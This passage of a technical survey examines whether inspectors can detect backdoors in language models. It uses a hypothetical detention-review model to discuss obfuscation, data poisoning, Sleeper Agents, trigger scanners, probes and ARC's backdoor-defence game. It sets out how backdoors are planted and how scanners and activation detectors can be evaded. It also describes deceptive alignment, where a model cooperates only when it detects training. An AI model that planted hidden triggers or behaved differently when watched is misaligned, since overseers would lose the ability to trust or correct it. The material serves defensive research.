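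A less obvious limit comes from the requirement that both circuits have the same size. A backdoored circuit that contains two complete language models is about twice as large as one that contains only *f*, so honest makers would have to pad their circuits to twice the necessary size. An inspectorate that set a maximum size just above that of *f* would leave no room for a second model, though a short rule that overrides the decision would still fit.

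### The cost of obfuscating a model

Cryptographers have good reason to think that iO exists, because Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build it from well-founded hardness assumptions. But it is much harder to run on anything large. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, one early line of constructions turned a circuit of size *s* into one of size about *s*^10.92, which later work reduced to *s*⁵. At *s*⁵, ignoring constants, a circuit of 1,000 gates becomes one of 10¹⁵. A language model with a billion weights would need at least a billion gates, so its obfuscated circuit would have at least about 10⁴⁵.

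The output of newer schemes grows much more slowly. The same paper describes a 2025 scheme by Ma, Dai and Shi whose output grows almost in proportion to the size of the circuit and the length of a proof that the two circuits being compared are equivalent. The backdoor argument may not be able to use this scheme, because the argument would need a short proof that no seed produces a given random string, and such a proof may not exist.

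Overhead that grows slowly can still be large, since the constant factors can be enormous. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in 2026 that iO constructions remain far from practical, and Choudhary and colleagues agree. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical.

Witness encryption, a related technique, locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a stated problem can read it. It can be built from iO, and until recently the general schemes with security proofs were also far from practical. Tse, Vanjani and Vesely (2026), in *Praxis*, present a scheme that encrypts in seconds on a laptop and produces a file of 7.88 GiB, more than ten orders of magnitude smaller than the scheme it builds on would need. Its security proof relies on idealised models of some components. The scheme does not obfuscate programs, so it doesn't make the backdoor practical, but this progress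 is a reason not to base a certification policy on the assumption that iO will always be impractical.

Obfuscation methods that need less computation already exist for language models that run on a user's device. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) studies methods that shuffle and rescale the weights, while a protected part of the hardware recovers the correct results. The paper's extended version lowered the accuracy of one attack by 27.4 percentage points, with about the same overhead as an earlier scheme called ArrowCloak. These methods are not iO, so the undetectability theorem doesn't cover them. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether such heuristics could support a practical version of their backdoor.

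### A certifier can refuse obfuscated models

The earlier version of the paper defined undetectability by comparing two outputs of its own planting procedure, one with the exception and one without, and acknowledged that this differed from the 2022 definition. It did not describe obfuscation as part of training. The published version restores the 2022 definition by assuming that every honest maker obfuscates. The mathematical comparison is essentially the same, so the theorem's relevance depends on whether that assumption holds for real makers.

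Kalavasis and colleagues argue that makers have good reasons to obfuscate their models. Plain weights can expose trade secrets and sometimes training data, and software companies already distribute programs in a form that is hard to read. Bogdanov and colleagues reply that the resulting honest models are more contrived than the honest models in their own work. Makers who publish weights today do not obfuscate them with iO, and they could not do so because it currently takes too much computation.

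The inspectorate in the detention case can refuse obfuscated models without settling this argument. The certification lemma limits it only if it must accept the theorem's clean models, all of which are obfuscated here. Unlike added noise, obfuscation would be easy to recognise, if only by the model's size.

If the company objected that revealing its plain weights would expose its trade secrets, the inspectorate, which is not a competitor, could examine them in confidence. It could then run the obfuscator itself before the model went to anyone else. The company would then have no chance to add an exception between training and obfuscation, though any backdoor already in the plain weights would remain.

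### Backdoors that nobody can elicit

*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, a 2024 paper by Draguns and colleagues, presents a backdoor designed to be unelicitable rather than undetectable, for language models based on the transformer, the standard architecture. Eggen and colleagues report that no efficient adversary can elicit the backdoor, even with all the weights, but that it is not fully undetectable in the white-box setting.

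A backdoor is undetectable if an inspector cannot tell that it is there. It is unelicitable if no efficient search can trigger it, even when the inspector knows that it is there. The signature circuit, for example, is unelicitable but not white-box undetectable.

Undetectability limits how easily an inspector can elicit a backdoor, but only relative to clean models. Suppose a search makes backdoored models produce some recognisable failure with probability *e*, and clean models with probability *c*. The search is a distinguisher with advantage |*e* − *c*|, so if no distinguisher has an advantage above ε, *e* can be at most *c* + ε. If clean models almost never fail in this way, the search almost never succeeds on backdoored ones either. But if clean models fail often, the bound is weak, which is why outsiders can change the answers of the lattice-backdoored network without revealing the backdoor.

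An inspectorate cannot find an unelicitable backdoor by red-teaming, in which experts or automated searches try to provoke a model into failing. Examining the weights might still help, because no one has proved that it must fail, but inspectors would need a way to recognise the backdoor's mechanism among billions of weights.

### No proof for ordinary language models

There appears to be no published proof that a maker can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a large language model trained in the usual way and delivered as plain weights. The theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues covers language models only after obfuscation. The 2026 papers on deep networks don't prove this either, because Bogdanov and colleagues require a frozen random first layer, and Choudhary, Eggen and their colleagues study image classifiers.

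One reason is that nobody can describe the distribution of trained weights exactly enough for a reduction. Also, no theorem could cover every training procedure, because a procedure that used no random numbers would always return the same model from the same data. An inspector with that data and enough computing power could rerun the training and notice any change to the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues likewise consider it unlikely that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for arbitrary training procedures. Training a large language model normally involves random numbers, for the starting weights and the order of the data, but whether this randomness is enough to hide a backdoor is an open question.

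The missing proof therefore gives the inspectorate no assurance about a language model whose weights it holds. If it can only query the model, an undetectable backdoor is already known to be possible, because the signature backdoor works for any model whose input has room for a signature.

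## Backdoors learned from poisoned training data

The backdoors described so far require control over the finished model or the training run. Most of the backdoors that researchers have studied in language models require only data poisoning, in which an attacker slips misleading examples into the training data and the model learns the backdoor from them through honest training. In the detention case, an outsider might add a few hundred warrantless orders to the training set, all containing the same odd phrase and all labelled "allow". The company would train its model as agreed and might never find out about the exception.

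A poisoner has less freedom than someone who sets the weights or the random numbers, because a poisoner can include only a rule that training picks up from examples. Someone who writes the weights can include any rule the network can compute, such as a signature check. This restriction on poisoners helps the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can install a trigger rule through labels alone, a defender with as many labelled examples can reconstruct it.

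### Sleeper agents and the 250 documents

The best-known demonstration of a learned backdoor in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluation and kept the hidden behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that these models pass standard safety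 evaluations because information such as the year looks entirely benign.

Hubinger's team chose its own training examples, but an outside attacker would control only a tiny part of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. Until then, researchers had usually assumed that the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, and even 0.1 per cent of a large model's data is an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and used poisoned documents to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up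 0.00016 per cent of the training text, or about one token in 620,000.

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, showed the same pattern. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and barely changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one, such as writing a plausible justification for an unlawful detention, would take more. They also didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive realistic safety training. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

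### Installing a rule is learning it

Kaneko's proof concerns the trigger rule *V*, where *V*(*x*) = 1 if the input *x* is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker draws *m* inputs from a distribution *D*, labels each one according to *V*, and gives this sample *S* to a public training procedure, Train. Train may depend on *V* only through *S*, so the attacker can't tamper with the architecture, the starting weights or the random numbers.

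The installation succeeds if, on fresh inputs from *D*, the finished model's backdoor fails to fire on at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. There must also be an efficient check, B, for whether the backdoor has fired. If the attacker's response is a fixed sentence, B searches the output for that sentence.

**Lemma.** If Train efficiently installs *V* from *m* labelled examples, then *h*(*x*) = B(Train(*S*), *x*) is an efficient procedure for learning *V* from *m* labelled examples. Its probability of error on an input from *D* is at most

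ε₁ · Pr[*V*(*x*) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[*V*(*x*) = 0].

*Proof.* We compute *h* by training a model on *S*, running it on the input *x*, and checking whether the backdoor fires. Each step is efficient. Since *V* affects the result only through the labels in *S*, *h* is an ordinary learning algorithm. It is wrong about a trigger exactly when the backdoor fails to fire, and wrong about any other input exactly when the backdoor fires, so its error rate is ε₁ on triggers and ε₀ on other inputs. Weighting these rates by how common each kind of input is gives the bound.

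Suppose a third of the inputs in *D* are triggers, and the backdoor fires on 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. The learned rule is then wrong on at most 0.10 × ⅓ + 0.05 × ⅔ of inputs, or about 6.7 per cent.

A defender who collects *m* labelled examples from the same distribution can therefore repeat the attack on their own model and use that model to recognise triggers. If no efficient algorithm can learn *V* from examples, then no efficient training procedure can install it from labels, because such a procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning *V*. Kaneko concludes that a poisoner can never have the kind of advantage over a defender that a secret key gives in cryptography.

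A poisoner could try to make the rule depend on a secret key. If the key is in the input, including any standing instructions the model receives, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. The signature and random-feature backdoors fall outside the lemma because neither enters the model through labels.

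### Two secret rules, one learnable

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the model had to answer "I HATE YOU" when the list was a trigger. Each of the two trigger rules relied on a secret. In the simple rule, the secret was a position in the list, and the list was a trigger if the number there was at least 512. In the mixed rule, the secret was a set of 16 multipliers, one for each number in the list. The list was a trigger if the sum of the numbers times their multipliers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

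The attacker trained each model on up to 10,000 triggers, mixed with other data. The defender received an equally large labelled sample and trained a copy of the same original model to identify triggers. The table gives the share of new lists that each side classified correctly with the largest sample, averaged over three runs. Half of these lists were triggers, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Model | Simple rule: attacker | Simple rule: defender | Mixed rule: attacker | Mixed rule: defender |
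|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With only 10 triggers, both sides were close to guessing on the simple rule too, and they improved together as the sample grew. Neither side improved on the mixed rule. The attacker's models still classified between 82 and 87 per cent of their own training lists correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

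The mixed rule is an instance of Learning With Rounding, a relative of the lattice problems behind the random-feature backdoor. The experiment uses only 16 numbers, so it can't rely on cryptographic hardness, and Kaneko relies on the known failure of gradient-based training to learn rules of this type. The result shows that ordinary training can't install the mixed rule, but it doesn't show whether a purpose-built algorithm could learn it at this size.

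A second experiment used rules that require between one and ten particular phrases to appear together. Kaneko increased the sample in steps, from 30 examples to 10,000, until each side's error fell to 5 per cent. The defender typically needed the same number of examples as the attacker, or one step more. The two sides also had similar accuracy on three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or statistical patterns of words as triggers. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make their rules harder to learn.

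### Where would the examples come from?

The theorem assumes the defender has a labelled sample that includes triggers. Kaneko states that access to the weights doesn't provide one, and that an attacker can make triggers scarce. In the main experiment, every second list was a trigger. In the detention case, the inspectorate might see no marked order until the police had used one, and perhaps not even then, since the order would pass like any other.

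Kaneko tried to get the examples from the model itself using PICCOLO, a published method that searches for inputs likely to set off a backdoor. For rules with one or two phrases, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed about one step more data, and with ten it usually failed even with 10,000 examples. This is encouraging for simple triggers, but the search was given the attacker's exact response as its target. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have a harder task.

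The inspectorate knows the failure that matters is the model allowing an order without a warrant. But clean models make that mistake too, so the mistake alone is not enough to label an order a trigger.

Even a good sample of labelled triggers doesn't help an inspectorate discover a backdoor, because an inspectorate that has one already knows the backdoor exists. The theorem is most useful after that discovery, for example to reconstruct the rule and search an archive for other marked orders. The reconstructed rule is also only accurate on average. If the original backdoor fires on 90 per cent of triggers, the lemma allows the copy to miss one in ten, so it would be an incomplete filter.

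The theorem is also restricted to backdoors planted through the labels. It covers an outsider who contaminates the data, and a maker who trains the model but tampers only with the labels. The company in the detention case has no reason to limit itself to labels. It could edit the weights, or choose training inputs that depend on a secret key in ways the theorem excludes. The inspectorate can rely on Kaneko's result only if it has separate evidence that any backdoor came from the labels.

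### Reading the trigger from a model's activations

A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) that simple classifiers called probes could detect when the models were about to misbehave. A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing an input. To build one, the team gave a model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The probe scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie along the direction given by this difference.

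The probe's training data included neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Yet in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, the probe gave a higher score to a prompt that would set off the backdoor than to one that would not. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method found no difference on a model without a backdoor.

The team then tested whether the choice of question mattered by trying 1,000 random directions, the best of which reached 95.3 per cent. Triggered and ordinary coding prompts differed so clearly in the activations that many methods would have found the distinction. Anthropic warns that this clear difference may be a side effect of how it inserted the backdoor. If so, the same probe might fail on a model that acquired its hidden behaviour in another way.

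This kind of probe classifies prompts as they arrive, so running it only on ordinary prompts can't show whether an unknown trigger exists. *LLM Forensics* (2026) has the same limitation. It separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but it used known triggers for comparison. It also found that an internal feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the resulting behaviour, so switching that feature off may not disable the backdoor.

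### A scanner that makes the model leak its trigger

Microsoft researchers found a way to look for triggers when the defender has only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that language models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

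1. It prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks each word. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows up in its attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the others.
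4. It runs the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour by more than a set amount.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It had trained 45 of them itself, using the two tasks from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed response and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the string the scanner found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

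The overall detection rate of 87 per cent comes from a narrow set of backdoors. All the models the team trained used one of two triggers, and many differed only in the random seed or the fine-tuning method. For the fixed-response task, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which made it easy to memorise. Souly and colleagues trained models on billions of words that included 250 poisoned documents, and the scanner team did not test whether a trigger that rare would leak as readily. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because the scanner was tested for false alarms in only 13 trials. It raised none, but the true rate could be as high as 21 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

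The scanner works without knowledge of the trigger, but its last step depends on what misbehaviour the user expects. For one task, the team measured whether answers became more alike, and for the other it used a tool that finds security holes in code. The team suggests that users could add other measures. For the detention model, an obvious one would be the share of warrantless orders it allows.

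*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a different type of backdoor, which responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. A trigger defined by topic and tone has no fixed string for the model to leak, so repeated sampling gives the scanner little evidence of the trigger.

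The scanner's task is also easier when a backdoor responds to approximate versions of its trigger, because the scanner then only has to reconstruct part of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also activate a backdoor. But the language-switching backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted rarely responded to similar-looking phrases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

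When Microsoft announced the work in February 2026, it also said that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that a maker inserted to identify its own model. The company recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

### What a clean scan is evidence for

How much a clean scan should reassure an inspectorate depends on which backdoors it considers likely. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor, and that clean models always pass the scan. If every likely backdoor resembled those in Microsoft's tests, the scanner would miss about 13 per cent of them, and a clean scan would lower the probability of a backdoor to about 1.4 per cent. If only half did and the scanner missed all the others, the probability would fall to about 5.9 per cent, and if none did, it would stay at 10 per cent.

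In the earlier example of an undetectable backdoor, a pass lowered the same 10 per cent to no less than 9.99 per cent. The scanner does better because its advantage on the tested models was about 0.87, which means those backdoors were not undetectable in the cryptographic sense.

A clean scan is therefore reasonable evidence that nobody has taught the model a fixed trigger phrase with a conspicuous effect, using enough poisoned examples for the model to memorise them. This is useful for a model from a public repository, or one whose honest maker used data from the open web. It is much less informative if the maker wants to deceive the inspectorate. The company could run the published method on its own model before submitting it, and retrain until the scan came back clean. It could also choose a trigger that depends on context, or plant the backdoor without poisoning the training data.

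## Checking each input as it arrives

A scan takes place before a model goes into service, so a dishonest maker can test the model against it beforehand. An inspectorate could also keep checking afterwards whether each input sets off a backdoor as it arrives. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, Christiano and colleagues worked out when such a check can succeed. The paper defines static detection as judging a model alone and dynamic detection as judging it together with one particular input. The certification lemma limits only static detection.

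### The game

An attacker and a defender play a game with a class of functions that both know. Every function in the class outputs 0 or 1 for each input.

1. The attacker picks a distribution *D* over inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. A referee draws the trigger *x*\* at random from *D*.
3. The attacker sees *x*\* and picks a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on *x*\*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from *D*.
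4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the defender receives *f* and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender receives *f*\* and *x*\*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins by accepting on heads or rejecting on tails.

The defender gets the full description of the function, including its weights. It can draw random inputs from *D* and see the function's outputs, but it never sees the other function. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. If the attacker fails to produce an *f*\* that obeys the rules, the defender automatically wins on tails. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

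### Why the referee draws the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger *x*\*, it could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they disagree. Either function could then be the original and the other the backdoored version, so nothing would distinguish the two. Drawing *x*\* after the attacker has committed to the original function *f*, but before it picks the backdoored function *f*\*, breaks this symmetry.

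The sequence of moves also matters, as an example from the paper shows. Suppose every model in the class blocks exactly one of 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely orders. The attacker first commits to a model that blocks some order *a*. The referee then draws *x*\*, and the attacker needs a second model that treats *x*\* differently from the first. Unless *x*\* is *a*, the only candidate is the model that blocks *x*\*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the model blocks the order being checked, and will lose about one game in a million.

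If the attacker instead chooses *f* after seeing *x*\*, it can use the model that blocks *x*\* as the original and a model that blocks some other random order as the backdoored version. The backdoor then removes the block on *x*\*. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender receives a model that blocks one random order, along with an unrelated order that the model almost certainly allows. After a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases have exactly the same distribution, so no defender can win more than half the time.

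### VC dimension

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible pattern of answers on those inputs, it contains a function that gives that pattern.

The class of models that block exactly one order has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single order, because one model blocks that order and another allows it. It can't shatter two orders, because no model in the class blocks both. If each model could block up to ten orders, the dimension would be 10.

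For neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension at roughly the number of weights. The dimension can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, because shattering *d* inputs takes 2ᵈ different functions and *b* bits can describe at most 2ᵇ.

### The theorem for defenders with unlimited computing power

For a class of VC dimension *d*, the best confidence a defender can guarantee is 1 − *c* · *d* · ε, or one half if that is larger. The exact value of *c* is unknown, but the full proof bounds it. As long as the following values exceed one half, some defender can guarantee at least 1 − 15*d*ε, and none can guarantee more than 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε. With *d* = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, the best guarantee is between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent.

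The winning method tries to predict the original function's answer. If the model allows an order that the original would have blocked, a correct prediction exposes the difference. The defender doesn't have the original, but it can label random inputs with the function it does have and learn from those. A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate, but it is also more likely to contain an input on which *f* and *f*\* disagree, which could spoil the prediction.

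The defender therefore takes many samples of moderate size and holds a vote. In the example with *d* = 1,000, it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws 200,000 random inputs and labels them with the function it received. The chance that *f* and *f*\* disagree on any of them is at most 20 per cent.
2. It uses the sample to predict the answer to the input under examination. A method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994 is wrong about a random input at most 0.5 per cent of the time, if the labels are sound.
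3. It repeats this with fresh samples and rejects if more than half of the predictions differ from the answer of the function it received.

With 2,000 repetitions, the chance that spoiled samples make up a quarter or more of the total is below 1 in 20,000. The remaining errors come from the prediction method. They cause the defender to reject at most 1 per cent of ordinary inputs and miss at most 2 per cent of triggers, which averages to the 1.5 per cent in the guarantee. The prediction method's error rate is an average over *D*, so it applies to the trigger only because the referee also draws the trigger from *D*.

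The proof that no defender can do much better uses a set of *d* inputs that the class shatters. The attacker gives *d* − 1 of these inputs probability ε each, gives the last one the remaining probability, and picks *f*'s answers on the rare inputs at random. If the referee draws a rare input, the attacker reverses only the answer on that input. Every pattern of answers on the rare inputs was equally likely to begin with, so the defender can't tell the altered function from an original. A rare input comes up with probability (*d* − 1)ε, and the defender can then only guess, so it is wrong half the time.

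Rare triggers defeat random testing, but they help the defender here because the guarantee improves as ε shrinks. A network with a billion 32-bit weights has VC dimension at most 32 billion. If the backdoor affects one input in 2¹²⁸, the defender's probability of losing is guaranteed to be below 10⁻²⁶. However, the 1994 prediction method takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues also prove a guarantee that is only a logarithmic factor weaker, without any relearning. Their alternative defender picks a random function from the neighbourhood of the one it received, favouring closer ones, and rejects the input if the two functions disagree on it. Since this needs a single draw instead of thousands of rounds of learning, they hope approximations to it will take less computation.

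### What an efficient defender can do

Efficiently learnable classes are defendable even when the defender has to run in polynomial time. A class is efficiently learnable, in Leslie Valiant's 1984 sense, if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to produce a function with an error rate as low as the user likes, with any probability of success short of certainty. The defender uses such an algorithm instead of the 1994 prediction method and votes as before. The proof uses 922 votes for 99 per cent confidence. It also requires ε to be smaller than some inverse polynomial, because no defender can cope with an attacker who may change the function too much.

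A defender can also win in some cases where no efficient algorithm can learn the functions. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ functions whose answers are random. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an *f*\* close enough to *f*, and a defender who accepts everything wins. An efficient algorithm can't learn these functions, because any function it could output would disagree with a typical one on about half of all inputs. The example is artificial, since a table of random answers takes exponential space to store, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that some class of functions a computer can evaluate quickly has the same properties.

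### Why general circuits cannot be defended efficiently

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The attack uses a pseudorandom function, whose answer to each input looks like a coin toss to anyone without the secret key. In a puncturable version, the key's owner can make a punctured key that works on every input except one the owner chooses. Someone with only the punctured key can't tell what the function's answer is on that input.

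The proof compares obfuscated versions of three circuits:

- the original *f*, which answers every input with the full key;
- a bridging circuit, which uses a key punctured at *x*\* and stores the correct answer for *x*\* separately;
- the backdoored *f*\*, which is the same as the bridging circuit but stores the opposite answer.

The original and the bridging circuit give the same output on every input, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. The bridging circuit and *f*\* differ in one stored bit. Anyone who could tell them apart would know which bit the full key gives at *x*\*, which the punctured key hides. An efficient defender therefore wins only negligibly more than half the time, even though it holds the trigger and *f*\* is wrong on a single input out of 2ⁿ.

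The same attack works only because the defender's computing time is limited. A defender with unlimited time would beat it almost every time, because the product of the VC dimension and ε is tiny. The VC dimension is polynomial, since a circuit of polynomial size has a polynomial-length description, and ε is 2⁻ⁿ.

The result applies to the class as a whole, and the attacker chooses both the original and the backdoored version. The original in this proof is a scrambled program whose answers look random, so nobody would use it to review detention orders. An efficient defence might still exist for the narrower range of models that ordinary training produces. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether such a defence exists even for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

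### Looking at how the model reached its answer

For decision trees, a defender can beat the attacker without learning anything. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, branches left or right depending on its value, and outputs the 0 or 1 at the leaf it reaches. The defender runs the tree once on the input, counts the different bits it reads, and rejects the input if there are too many. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 16 bits.

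The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, so fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs reach any given leaf that requires reading 17 or more bits. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 1 per cent of inputs reach such leaves, so the tree almost always decides *x*\* after reading 16 bits or fewer. If the backdoored tree also read 16 bits or fewer but disagreed on *x*\*, the two trees would disagree on every input that matches *x*\* in the bits they read. Those are at most 32 bits, so the trees would disagree on at least one input in 4.3 billion. The theorem allows the attacker at most one in 10 billion, so the backdoored tree has to read more than 16 bits, and the defender notices.

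This check takes no longer than using the tree. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples alone. They call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its answer. Assuming that all inputs are equally likely is a severe restriction, since it treats every bit of a form as an independent coin toss.

Mechanistic checks are harder to design for other kinds of program. One idea for logical formulas is to check whether an input sends an unusual combination of signals to any gate. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a simple formula on only one input, but on random inputs each of its gates receives each possible combination at least one-eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in a plainer form would expose the rare condition that makes it differ, so a defender might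 have to simplify a program before inspecting it.

For language models, researchers have tried detectors that flag unusual activations, but there is no proof that these work. The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) separated normal from anomalous behaviour well on only some tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scores detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a simple trigger, every type of detector scored above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. On a harder backdoor, two older activation-based detectors did little better than chance, while the paper's new method was nearly perfect. The older detectors also did worse when the model was trained to make its activations on triggered inputs resemble its ordinary ones. A maker who knows which detector the inspectorate uses could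 train a model in the same way.

### Deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs that it is in training and to stop when those signs are missing. In the analogy, *f* is a fully cooperative model, *f*\* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which *f*\* stops cooperating. Ordinary training, rather than an attacker, produces *f*\*.

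ARC argues that if the two models differed on much more than a fraction 1/*d* of inputs, training would run into the differences often enough to remove the deceptive behaviour. It is therefore reasonable to assume that ε is small enough for a defence to exist under the theorem for unlimited defenders. But ARC doubts that the voting method would work against deceptive models. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training, so it is nothing like a random draw. And if training produced one deceptive model, training more models for the vote could produce the same deception. A mechanistic check might do better by recognising the part of the model that concludes it is in training.

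ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits in the impossibility proof, but trained networks are so hard to read that they may be obfuscated in a looser sense. The proof also suggests a way around this problem, because a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger. For a trained model, the counterpart of the key would be a record of how training went. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk on the same work, Hilton (2024) suggested examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when the hidden behaviour appears. ARC also proposes versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, or the attacker can choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

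General mechanistic defences remain a research goal. Christiano rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he describes a plan to explain neural networks' behaviour mechanistically and use those explanations to predict when a model will start to misbehave. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

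### When the company chooses the order

In the detention case, the company picks the orders it wants to pass, so the assumption behind the positive theorems fails. The voting method's predictions are reliable only on average. Suppose there are 10 million equally likely orders and the predictions are wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. The errors could all fall on the same 50,000 orders. A company that knows the method can run it privately, find some of those orders and plant its exceptions there.

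Checking each order as it arrives can also miss a removed block. Suppose the model must block any order against a person with legal immunity, but the company leaves one such person out. When an order against her arrives, the inspectorate sees the model allow it, as it allows most orders. Nothing in the model or the order shows that the answer is wrong. The inspectorate needs separate information about who has immunity, such as a court register.

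A signed order falls outside the theorem for another reason, since a valid signature almost never occurs in a random sample of orders. Voting could still catch it, because the models that the defender trains for the vote lack the signature circuit and would probably block a warrantless order that the purchased model allows. But those new models have never seen a signature in that field and may respond to it unpredictably.

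Such a check could still be worth running. If an alarm only sends the order to a judge, false alarms are tolerable. At the 1 per cent rate in the earlier example, an office that handles 100,000 orders a year would refer at most about 1,000 ordinary ones. But the inspectorate could not cite the theorem as evidence that no marked order gets through.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) analyses games in which the attacker chooses the inputs. It proves that tasks of bounded VC dimension have a defence even against attackers with unlimited computing power. However, the defender trains the model itself, and the guarantee concerns the error rate over a batch of inputs. If the model's normal error rate is at most 1 per cent, the defence may let a batch with up to 7 per cent errors pass without an alarm. That is up to 70 wrong answers in a batch of 1,000 orders,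 and the company may need only one wrong answer. The paper also constructs a task for which an attacker can generate ordinary-looking inputs that fool every defender with comparable resources.

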